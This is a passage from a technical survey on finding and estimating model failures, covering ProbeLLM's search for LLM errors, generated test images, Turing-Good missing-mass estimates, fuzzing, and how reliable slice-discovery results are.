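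In its last step, ProbeLLM selects a few failures from the centre of each group and some from its edge. It pairs each failure from the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly, then prompts a language model to describe what the failures have in common. One group in the paper consists of errors in calculations with 32-bit numbers. If the nearest successes were the same calculations with 8-bit numbers, the pairs would suggest that the length of the numbers matters. Without the pairs, the description might be "errors in binary arithmetic", which is too broad.

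A footnote in ProbeLLM defines "boundary" in an empirical, diagnostic sense, not as a formal decision boundary. The pairs of failures and successes give only clues about where this boundary lies. ProbeLLM picks each success from the questions already asked, so the success may differ from the failure in several ways. The method does not write further questions to find out which difference matters.

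The paper also offers a proof that the local search can identify a failure region from one failure. The proof assumes that every question near the failure has at least a probability p of failing as well. The probability that n new questions include at least one failure is then at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30%, five questions will find a second failure at least 83% of the time. But a second failure shows only that the first was not unique, and doesn't show where the failures stop. The proof also takes for granted that neighbours can fail too, which is the assumption that supporters of the nearness view have to defend.

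### What ProbeLLM found

The researchers tested 12 language models, starting from five benchmarks and running 100 tests for each. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 71% to 90% wrong with ProbeLLM, compared with 38% to 67% with an earlier method called AutoDetect.

For four of the models, the researchers compared the groups with those from failures on the benchmarks alone.

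| Model | Groups, benchmarks | Average size | Groups, ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

The paper interprets the smaller groups as a more detailed picture of the failures, but they could also be fragments of wider regions, like "zebras with people". When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouped them again, many groups contained only ProbeLLM's failures. This is better evidence that the search finds failures that the benchmarks miss.

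For the five models with published figures, the clustering left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left 37% ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect. The ungrouped failures may be isolated mistakes, or they may belong to regions that the search had barely explored when it used up its 100 tests.

Five people with a background in computer science checked samples of the results. They judged 94% of the reference answers correct and agreed with the automatic judge every time. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions' faithfulness to the failures 4.3 out of 5 on average. But they saw only a few failures from each group, so a high rating does not rule out a description that is too broad or too narrow.

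The 6% of reference answers that are wrong could account for a larger share of the failures. If a model fails 31 of 100 tests and six of the references are wrong, up to six of the 31 failures (19%) could be correct answers that the judge marked as wrong.

The ablations vary the search depth, the tools, the generator and the clustering, one at a time. Building further on earlier questions raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. Questions written with the help of code or web search exposed more failures than questions that were simply reworded.

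The researchers varied the clustering settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so in 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. The researchers call this stable, but for the model with the lowest figure, almost half of the settings separated a typical pair or left one of the two out. The researchers did not run ablations on the error descriptions or the pairing with successes, so the case for these two steps rests on the reasoning behind them.

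### Generated and edited images

For photos, the evaluator needs a program that can produce new images. Early methods worked with simple shapes. DeepJanus, from *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), gradually changes the outline of a handwritten digit until it has two very similar images, one that the classifier reads correctly and one that it misreads. Many such pairs trace the "frontier" of the classifier's behaviour. The misread digits near the frontier are still easy for people to read if the classifier is poor, but hard to read if it is good.

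The frontier follows the classifier's decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another, so it is not always the edge of a failure region. Every classifier has a decision boundary, and a classifier is not wrong to be unsure about an image that really is halfway between a 5 and a 6. The boundary can also run back and forth through a failure region, as it must among snowy signs if the classifier recognises 40% of them.

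*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, a method that searches for this boundary with an image generator. Mimicry blends the generator's internal description of an image with that of an image from the classifier's second most likely class, until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. This can take up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image. About 20 people per dataset then said which classes they recognised. They saw the original class in 46% of the handwritten digits, but in only 19% of the images based on ImageNet, a large photo collection. In 29% of the ImageNet images, they saw none of the possible classes.

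A classifier's apparent mistake may not count as a failure if altering the image changed its true class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often this happens. They altered generated images until a classifier gave the wrong answer, then had two people judge each image. The table shows their results, at the smaller of two initial step sizes, for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

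| Intended class | Apparent errors | Valid images | Still the intended class | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Small photos of objects | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

An evaluator who trusted the generator would have counted 44 errors on digits, but the judges confirmed only six. For pizzas, nearly all the errors were real. The share of apparent errors that are real varies so much between classes that a figure for one class cannot be applied to another.

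Editing a real photo is safer, because most of the image stays the same. *DILLEMA* (2025) edits existing photos with a language model and a diffusion model. In a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet photos, people found only one that no longer matched its label. For driving scenes, they checked only 13 images and judged that the edits had preserved the pedestrians in 11 of them (84.6%).

The ImageNet result can't be compared directly with the table because DILLEMA sampled from all the edited photos, whereas Maryam and colleagues checked only those the classifier got wrong. Photos that no longer match their label after editing are likely to be among the apparent errors. If the classifier had missed only ten of the 300 photos, the one photo that no longer matched its label could have been a tenth of the apparent errors.

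An editor can also change more than the evaluator asked for. If it turns the sky grey while adding snow to a sign, the new photo does not help distinguish "snow" from "snow under a grey sky". *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests models that work with both images and text by editing photos with recent models such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and it includes a check for this problem. Two other models mark the pixels that the edit should affect. The check requires enough change inside the marked area and very little outside it, so it should reject a snowy sign with a new sky.

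Other work tries to measure how many test images are usable. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people judge whether each image keeps its label and how realistic it looks. It also reports how often they are unsure of the label, since a high rate suggests the images make no sense even to people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reduces the human work by training a model on a limited number of such judgements. The model uses measures of how much each test image differs from its original, most of which add information the others lack.

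*DiffGAN* (2024) estimates the total number of valid failures from a sample. Three experts label some of the apparent failures as valid or invalid, by majority vote. The method then resamples these labels many times to measure how much the valid share varies by chance. If 60 of 100 labelled failures are valid, an evaluator with 1,000 apparent failures would estimate that about 600 are valid, with a likely range of roughly 500 to 700.

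### Error rates that depend on the generator

Even without the invalid inputs, the error rate on generated inputs need not match the error rate in use. The software tester's failure rate counts every possible input equally, although a program's users may never enter most of them. A generator produces its own mix of inputs, and a search that favours failures moves that mix further from the one in use. If the evaluator edits snow into half of 1,000 ordinary photos, and the edited snow is as hard as real snow, the classifier will miss about 32% of the 1,000, although its error rate in use is still 5%.

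The choice of generator alone can change the result substantially. ProbeLLM tested some of the same models with questions from three generators. The table gives the error rates of two models on questions derived from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model under test | Starting benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
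| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MMLU | 36% | 37% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MBPP | 46% | 35% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU | 38% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MBPP | 54% | 20% | 71% |

With only 100 tests per figure, chance could explain differences of ten points, but not the gap between 20% and 71%. Llama 3.3 may have written harder questions or supplied more wrong reference answers. Either way, none of these figures is the rate at which users would see the models fail.

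An evaluator who knows how common snow is on real roads can correct for the mix by weighting the error rates accordingly. This works only if the classifier's error rate is the same on edited snow as on real snow, and artificial tests can give badly wrong estimates of real performance. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when a robot arm would fail to push a block into place and when a small racing car would fail to follow its track. A predictor based only on simulations was 11% accurate for the arm and 36% for the car. The simulation of the arm, for example, left out the arm's mechanics.

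The researchers then ran a limited number of trials on the real machines, choosing conditions the simulation had marked safe. After each later trial, they updated the predictor and picked the next condition from those it still rated safe, far from the ones already tested. Accuracy rose to 89% for the arm and 100% for the car. The equivalent for stop signs would be to find a likely edge with edited photos, then photograph real signs just beyond it.

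## Estimating the probability of failures not yet seen

Testing outwards from a known failure cannot reveal a region where the evaluator has never seen a failure. Even without mapping every region, though, the evaluator can estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. A "kind" is any group of errors that the evaluator counts as one, such as all the misses on snowy signs.

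Unlike the nearness view, the estimate does not depend on similar inputs failing together. The computer scientist John Rushby long ago saw little justification for extrapolating from tested software inputs to untested ones, because software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, whereas a bridge behaves continuously and so can be tested at a few critical points. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that statisticians now have methods that do not assume continuity and rely instead on how often each kind turns up in a random sample.

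### Counting the kinds seen once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate while working on Germany's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War:

estimated missing mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose the evaluator of the stop-sign classifier collects 200 errors at random. Snow accounts for 72 of them, 114 belong to other kinds that occurred at least twice, and 14 are the only ones of their kind. To estimate how often a new error would be of a kind not yet seen, the evaluator can set aside each error in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. Only the 14 errors that are the only ones of their kind have no match, so the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

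The same result follows from the probabilities. If a kind makes up a share p of all errors, the chance that n random errors include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average contribution to the missing mass is therefore:

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the kind exactly once is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate:

p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p. For a kind that makes up 1% of errors, they are 0.134% and 0.135% when n is 200. Adding up the values for all kinds gives an estimate that is close to the missing mass on average, even though the evaluator knows neither the shares nor the number of kinds. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that the average overestimate is at most 1/n, which is half a percentage point here.

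About 7% of future errors should therefore be of new kinds. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, new kinds of error should occur on 5% × 7%, or 0.35%, of inputs. Dividing the 14 kinds by the 4,000 inputs it took to find 200 errors gives the same figure. Bubeck and colleagues' version of the formula allows this division because it counts only the "interesting" items among all the draws.

A kind of failure counts as seen after a single error. Twenty misses on snowy signs at night would make snow a known kind, even though they represent only 27% of the snowy photos. The missing mass therefore does not measure how well the known errors cover any one region. Measuring that requires other methods, such as capture-recapture.

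The estimate from 200 errors is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by no more than:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 200 errors and a probability of 95%, this margin is 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 43%. Guaranteeing a margin of five points would take about 10,300 errors. The estimate is usually closer than the guaranteed margin, which has to cover the worst case. An older result shows that the mean squared error is below 1/n, so with 200 errors the estimate is typically off by less than about seven points, a limit still as large as the estimate itself.

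### Software testing as the discovery of species

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that test software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and its species is how the software responds, such as the path it takes through its code.

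Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

AFL never made the library crash, so if crashing is part of what defines a species, any input that causes a crash must belong to a species not yet seen. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash, and the tester can estimate this limit without having found a failure. A classifier usually makes errors throughout testing, so its evaluator has to count kinds of error directly.

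Estimating how many species remain is a different problem. Böhme uses a formula that ecologists call Chao1:

estimated total = species seen + (species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice)

At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice. The estimated total was about 6,370 paths, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of them. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. By that later estimate, AFL had already found 91% of the paths at 12 hours.

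The estimated number of unseen kinds is unstable. With the evaluator's 14 kinds seen once, the formula adds 14 unseen kinds if seven other kinds turned up twice, but 49 if only two did. The estimated missing mass is 7% either way. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related formula to estimate the amount of knowledge in a language model that has not yet appeared in its output. Its estimate is more stable because it uses the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and so on.

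The missing mass is also usually the more useful quantity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

Böhme tested the formulas on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each. For four programs, the estimated number of paths came within 10% of the 100-hour estimate, which the study used as the true total, in the first 12 hours. For the other two, it took 48 hours. In one program, AFL had found about 7,700 paths by 100 hours and about 10,800 by 800 hours. The estimated chance of a new path varied little between runs on the same program. This suggests that the estimate is stable, though it could still be wrong in the same direction every time.

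### When the search adapts to what it finds

The formula requires every draw to come from the same set of probabilities. AFL breaks this rule because it keeps any input that reached a new path and changes it further, which raises the chance of reaching neighbouring paths. In the JPEG library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, then rose sharply at around six hours. The earlier estimates had not predicted this rise.

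Böhme argued in *STADS* that this bias fades as discoveries become rarer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when the search adapts. A tester who relies on them might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the adaptation.

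An evaluator can create the same bias by following up on known errors. Suppose the evaluator looks for one more example of each of the 14 kinds seen once, and finds one each time. There are now 214 errors and no kind seen exactly once, so the estimate drops from 7% to zero, even though the evaluator has learned nothing about the kinds not yet seen. Many of the searches described earlier work this way, including the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues and ProbeLLM's local search, so the formula does not apply directly to the errors they return.

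A search can also inflate the estimate. Some testing tools choose every input so that it takes a new path. Every path then appears exactly once, and the estimate stays at 100% even when only one path remains unseen. Böhme excludes such tools from the framework.

The formula also overestimates the probability when one test reveals several kinds at once. In *STADS*, an input can belong to many species if each line of code counts as one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a long branch that the tester first reaches on the 100th run. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting instead the runs that contain at least one such element gives 3/100, or 3%.

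On eight real programs, this change reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value. With the original formula, a tester would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. The same correction would suit an evaluator who collects errors from whole drives. If one drive through a snowstorm produces ten new kinds of error, the evaluator should count it as one drive with new errors rather than as ten independent discoveries.

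Bubeck and colleagues offer a way to adapt the search while avoiding most of the bias. Their problem is to find dangerous events in a simulated power grid, using several random sources of events. For each source, they calculate:

score = dangerous events seen once / draws from the source + c × √(ln(all draws) / draws from the source)

Here c sets how much to add for uncertainty. An event counts as "seen once" only if no other source has produced it. The next draw is made at random from the source with the highest score. The rule resembles the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues, except that repeating an error does not raise a source's score. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the rule finds events as fast as a search given the number of unseen events left in each source, if the sources are very large, equal in size and non-overlapping, and all events within a source are equally likely.

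Even a perfectly random search represents only the inputs it can produce. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Similarly, a random sample of summer photos might give the stop-sign classifier a missing mass close to zero, but the evaluator would still not know how well the classifier recognizes stop signs in snow.

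### An upper bound on users' risk

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (July 2026) apply the formula to the decision to release software. They treat each encounter between a trial user and a bug as a random draw. They intend the number of bugs encountered exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters, as an upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a bug that testing missed.

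The argument divides bugs into ordinary ones, which can turn up repeatedly, and a "reservoir" of endless one-off bugs, each with a negligible probability. If every bug seen once came from the reservoir, the most likely value for the reservoir's total probability would be exactly the Turing-Good estimate. But some of those bugs are ordinary ones that happened to turn up only once. The estimate counts them toward the probability of unseen bugs even though they are now known, so it is too high on average.

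The words "on average" matter a great deal here. The researchers simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true risk | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With 25 encounters, the estimate was below the true risk in 47% of samples, although the researchers describe it as "never understating" the risk.

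The 89% figure for 100 encounters is no better. In about 89% of those samples, testing had already found all 20 bugs, so the true risk was zero and no estimate could fall below it. In the rest, at least one bug was still missing, so the true risk was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if five or more bugs had turned up exactly once, and on average fewer than one did, so it was too low in nearly all of these samples.

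The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. With 25 encounters, McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any probability.

They also argue that the bound covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because a hidden bug cannot affect more users than the bug blocking it. This holds only until the blocking bug is fixed. Suppose a sign-in bug stops 30% of users. Testers see it many times, so it adds nothing to the count of bugs seen once. When the developers fix it, those 30% may all hit a second bug that nobody could reach before. The researchers say that each estimate is valid only for the current state of the software. Retraining a classifier also changes its errors, so the evaluator needs a new random sample afterwards.

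Lists of reported bugs are unsuitable data because people usually file a bug once, however many users it affects, so nearly every bug would appear rare. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas instead recommend automatic crash records, which include every encounter with a bug, but their evidence comes only from simulations.

### Blind-spot mass

A kind of input that appears once or twice in the data is no longer unseen, but the evaluator still knows little about it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to include kinds with few examples. They call each kind of input a state:

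blind-spot mass = total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples

When τ is 1, the blind-spot mass is the ordinary missing mass. Pal and colleagues use a τ of 5 in their main results, and the blind-spot mass is 94.9% both for recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that most of the inputs a system receives in use fall in states with too little data, and that this is a general property of machine learning.

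These figures are not error rates. A state with four examples counts as a blind spot even if the classifier gets all four right. Pal and colleagues connect the measure to accuracy with this formula, in which B is the blind-spot mass:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered states + B × accuracy in blind spots

The formula is correct, but it would hold for any division of the states, even by day of the week. With B at 95%, overall accuracy could still be anything from 0 to 100%. B limits accuracy only if the classifier does badly in the blind spots, which has to be measured separately.

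The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. One of their datasets has 1,533 recordings of people doing 14 activities, an average of about 110 per activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78, with an average of about 20 recordings each. The blind-spot mass rises at each step, although the recordings are the same. For the comparison with the hospital, Pal and colleagues divided their other set of recordings even more finely. The two figures of 94.9% may therefore agree because of how the researchers defined the states, so their agreement is weak evidence of a general law.

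Which categories count as blind spots also depends on the threshold τ. In one example τ is 150, so forward falls, with 122 recordings, count as a blind spot, but they would not if τ were 100.

Pal and colleagues present the measure as an application of Turing and Good's method, but they calculate all their results from the observed frequencies, treating a state's share of the data as its true probability. The figure for the hospital therefore means only that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions can include at most two codes, because each of those codes appeared at least five times.

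Observed frequencies also give unseen states a probability of zero. With τ at 1, this calculation always gives a blind-spot mass of zero, whereas the Turing-Good estimate would be the number of codes seen once divided by 275.

### Deciding when two errors are of one kind

The Turing-Good estimate is just as sensitive to how the evaluator divides the errors. The estimated missing mass is zero if all 200 errors count as one kind, "missed signs", because no kind then appears exactly once, and 100% if every photo counts as its own kind. Between these extremes, the evaluator has to decide whether a sign covered in wet snow and a sign covered in frost show the same failure, so readers can learn little from an estimate of 7% without knowing the rule for grouping errors.

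The formula works with any grouping of the errors, so the rule for grouping them has to come from one of the other four views. Under each view, an error can end up in a group of its own for different reasons. For example, if every failure that ProbeLLM's clustering left ungrouped counted as a separate kind, the estimated missing mass would be at least 32%.

People can also disagree about individual cases. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether pairs of bumblebee photos showed the same species and were right only 60% of the time. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because an apparent error that resembles no other may be a correct prediction with a wrong label. Each such case adds to the count of kinds seen once and raises the estimate.

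Failures that nobody recognises distort the estimate in the other direction, because it covers only the failures that the tester can identify. A fuzzer can count a security hole only if its monitoring tools detect it. Similarly, if the person who labels the stop signs makes the same mistake as the classifier, the error never enters the sample.

### Why no estimate works for every set of kinds

Suppose that the evaluator draws errors at random and classifies them perfectly. A larger sample then brings the estimate closer to the missing mass in percentage points. But the missing mass itself shrinks as the sample grows, so the error may remain large in comparison. If the true figure is one in a million and the estimate is three in a million, the difference is tiny, yet the evaluator expects three times as many surprises as there will be. Statisticians therefore also look at the relative error:

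relative error = |estimate / true missing mass − 1|

Here, an estimator is consistent if its relative error is almost certain to fall below any chosen threshold once the sample is large enough. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator is consistent for every possible set of kinds. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues gave a simpler proof in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018).

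The difficulty arises when frequency drops very quickly from one kind of error to the next. Suppose the most common kind accounts for half of all errors, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. The number of kinds seen exactly once then averages about 1.4, whether the evaluator has collected a thousand errors or a million. By chance it can be zero, one, two or three, and collecting more errors does not reduce this variation. When it is zero, the estimate is also zero, although infinitely many kinds remain unseen.

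The estimate can still be useful despite the theorem. The proof guarantees only that the relative error will keep having a more than 0.01% chance of exceeding 0.01%, although Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest values they could prove. The theorem also does not contradict McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee, which concerns the error in percentage points rather than the relative error.

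The Turing-Good estimate is consistent if we assume that the probabilities of the kinds, including the rare ones, roughly follow a power law. The kind ranked j then has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as common as the first. Under such a law, many kinds are seen only once, and their number grows with the sample.

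Ayed and colleagues show that for a power law the relative error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2), and that no other estimator can do better across all power laws. With α at 0.5, for example, an evaluator needs 100 times as many errors to reduce the relative error to about a third.

An evaluator cannot confirm such an assumption from the errors alone, because it concerns kinds of error too rare to have appeared. Knowledge of the setting can make it more or less plausible. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) considers the possibility that hazards on public roads are heavy-tailed, with many hazards that each occur very rarely. The Turing-Good estimate would suit such a distribution, but the missing mass would fall slowly. The paper warns that, in that case, the risk remaining after a vehicle goes into use "cannot be ignored".

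## Whether a slice's error rate holds for the whole group

The error rate in a discovered slice is a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails on the whole group. Slice discovery methods search for errors, so the slices they return tend to have a higher share of errors than the group does.

Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on photos of zebras with people. If a dataset has 200 such photos, the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. A method that returns only those 20 produces a coherent slice with 0% accuracy. A user could conclude that the classifier cannot recognise zebras when people are present, although it was right on the other 180 photos. This is a selection effect. The method chose the 20 photos partly because the classifier had failed on them, so they do not represent the group.

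Selection can also mislead when a method returns whole groups, because the method picks the worst of many. Suppose the evaluator divides 2,000 photos into 100 groups of 20, and every group has a true error rate of 5%. There is still an 80% chance that at least one group contains four or more errors. That group would have an observed error rate of at least 20%, enough to clear a ten-point margin, even though it is no harder than the others.

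Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes it in clinical trials, where researchers who search the data for the patients a treatment harms most tend to overestimate the harm in the group they pick. The usual confidence interval also contains the true effect less often than it should.

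### What people conclude from slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people who look at slices draw correct conclusions about the whole group. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photos, without planting any failures. For each of five object types (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, two methods that cluster images by appearance and by how the model handled them. As a baseline, they also made four groups of randomly chosen errors for each object type, bringing the total to 60 slices.

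The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each slice. For each slice, a participant looked at 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, and marked the images that matched the description. This produced 180 hypotheses, such as that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza.

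To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photos of the same object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing how well the model had done on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photos most similar to a plain description, such as "a photo of broccoli". They found at least 15 matching photos, the minimum required, for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

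| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors, and its advantage remained significant for required gaps from 10 to 40 points. Still, about a quarter of the checked hypotheses from Domino and half of those from PlaneSpot failed the test.

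Coherent slices were no more reliable than the others. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The selection effect would explain this, since 20 misclassified photos of zebras with people form a coherent slice however well the classifier does on the other 180 such photos.

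This is a problem for evaluations that treat coherence as the main sign of a good slice. Yu and colleagues, for example, emphasize coherence over performance because they want slices that people can interpret. However, the correlation comes from only about 85 hypotheses, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.29, so the study makes a strong link unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

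The participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. For 75% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, at least one of the three people described a different group from the others, and for 30% all three differed. The matching was lenient, because two descriptions counted as the same if either of two annotators thought so. People who see the same 20 images can therefore form quite different ideas of how far a failure extends.

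### How reliable the percentages are

The participants were all students, and they studied one model on familiar objects. Johnson and colleagues note that experts, such as clinicians, might interpret slices differently. The hypotheses are not independent, since each person wrote 12 and each slice produced three, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

Between 39% and 63% of the 180 hypotheses could be correct, depending on how many of the 44 without enough matching photos are right. Those 44 are unlikely to be a random selection, because matching photos are hardest to find for rare groups, which a model may have seen little of in training.

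The choice of comparison photos matters about as much. The model recognised 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked as most similar to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all the broccoli photos, apparently because CLIP favours clear, unobstructed views. If the model recognised 65% of the photos that fitted some description of broccoli, that would be 23 points below the first figure, and the hypothesis would count as correct. But it would be 7 points above the second, so the model would be doing better on this group than on broccoli in general.

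When Johnson and colleagues compared each group with all photos of the object, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%. In another version, they also changed the search to select photos that fitted the description better than the object's name alone, and the share rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last in all three versions, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

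The matching photos came from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so they could include some of the errors that had suggested the hypothesis. That would make the hypothesis look more correct than it was.

### Domino's descriptions on new images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier test that used images from a separate source. Domino had searched ImageNet photos of six objects, such as brooms and bananas, and automatically described each slice it found. The researchers searched for each description in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and labelled the first 50 images that matched it.

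They compared these descriptions with some from AdaVision, their own tool, in which a person guides the search. The user names a topic and marks the failures among the images the tool finds, and the tool then looks for similar images. For example, users found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow. To measure the failure rate of a finished topic, the researchers searched again by its name alone and left out images the user had already seen.

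| Description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, e.g. "a photo of a broom" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, filling in a template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, using a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

On average, the groups Domino described were harder than the plain ones, but by less than ten points. One slice's description was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", and ViT-H/14, the stronger of the two classifiers, failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it. The averages leave out descriptions that were nonsensical or did not mention the object, which were 62% of those from the template and 33% of those from the captioning model.

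Domino's result here is much worse than its 73% in the user study. This may be partly because people wrote the descriptions in the user study, whereas a program wrote them here. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the errors of classifiers this strong are less likely to form meaningful clusters.

The comparison favours AdaVision, because its users had found their topics in LAION-5B, whereas Domino's slices came from ImageNet. But the failures were not limited to LAION-5B. ViT-H/14 was 72.6% accurate on LAION-5B images of the AdaVision topics and 76.7% accurate on images of the same topics from a Google search.

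### Measuring the error rate on fresh inputs

An evaluator can check whether a slice's error rate holds for the whole group by settling on a description of the group, collecting new inputs that fit it without regard to whether the classifier gets them right, and counting the errors. If the evaluator changes the description after seeing the results, they need a fresh sample to test the new one.

Suppose a slice suggests that the stop-sign classifier misses 80% of muddy signs. The evaluator collects 50 new photos of muddy signs, and the classifier misses 12, or 24%. Chance could have made this figure too high or too low, so the evaluator needs an interval as well. The Wilson interval is a good choice:

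interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of inputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 errors in 50 inputs, the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. Muddy signs are therefore harder than average for this classifier, whose overall error rate is 5%, but much less hard than the slice suggested. The evaluator cannot quite be sure that the gap is at least ten points, because the interval's lower end is just under 15%.

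A more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval here, 12% to 36%, but fails badly when there are few errors. If the classifier makes no errors on 20 photos, this formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

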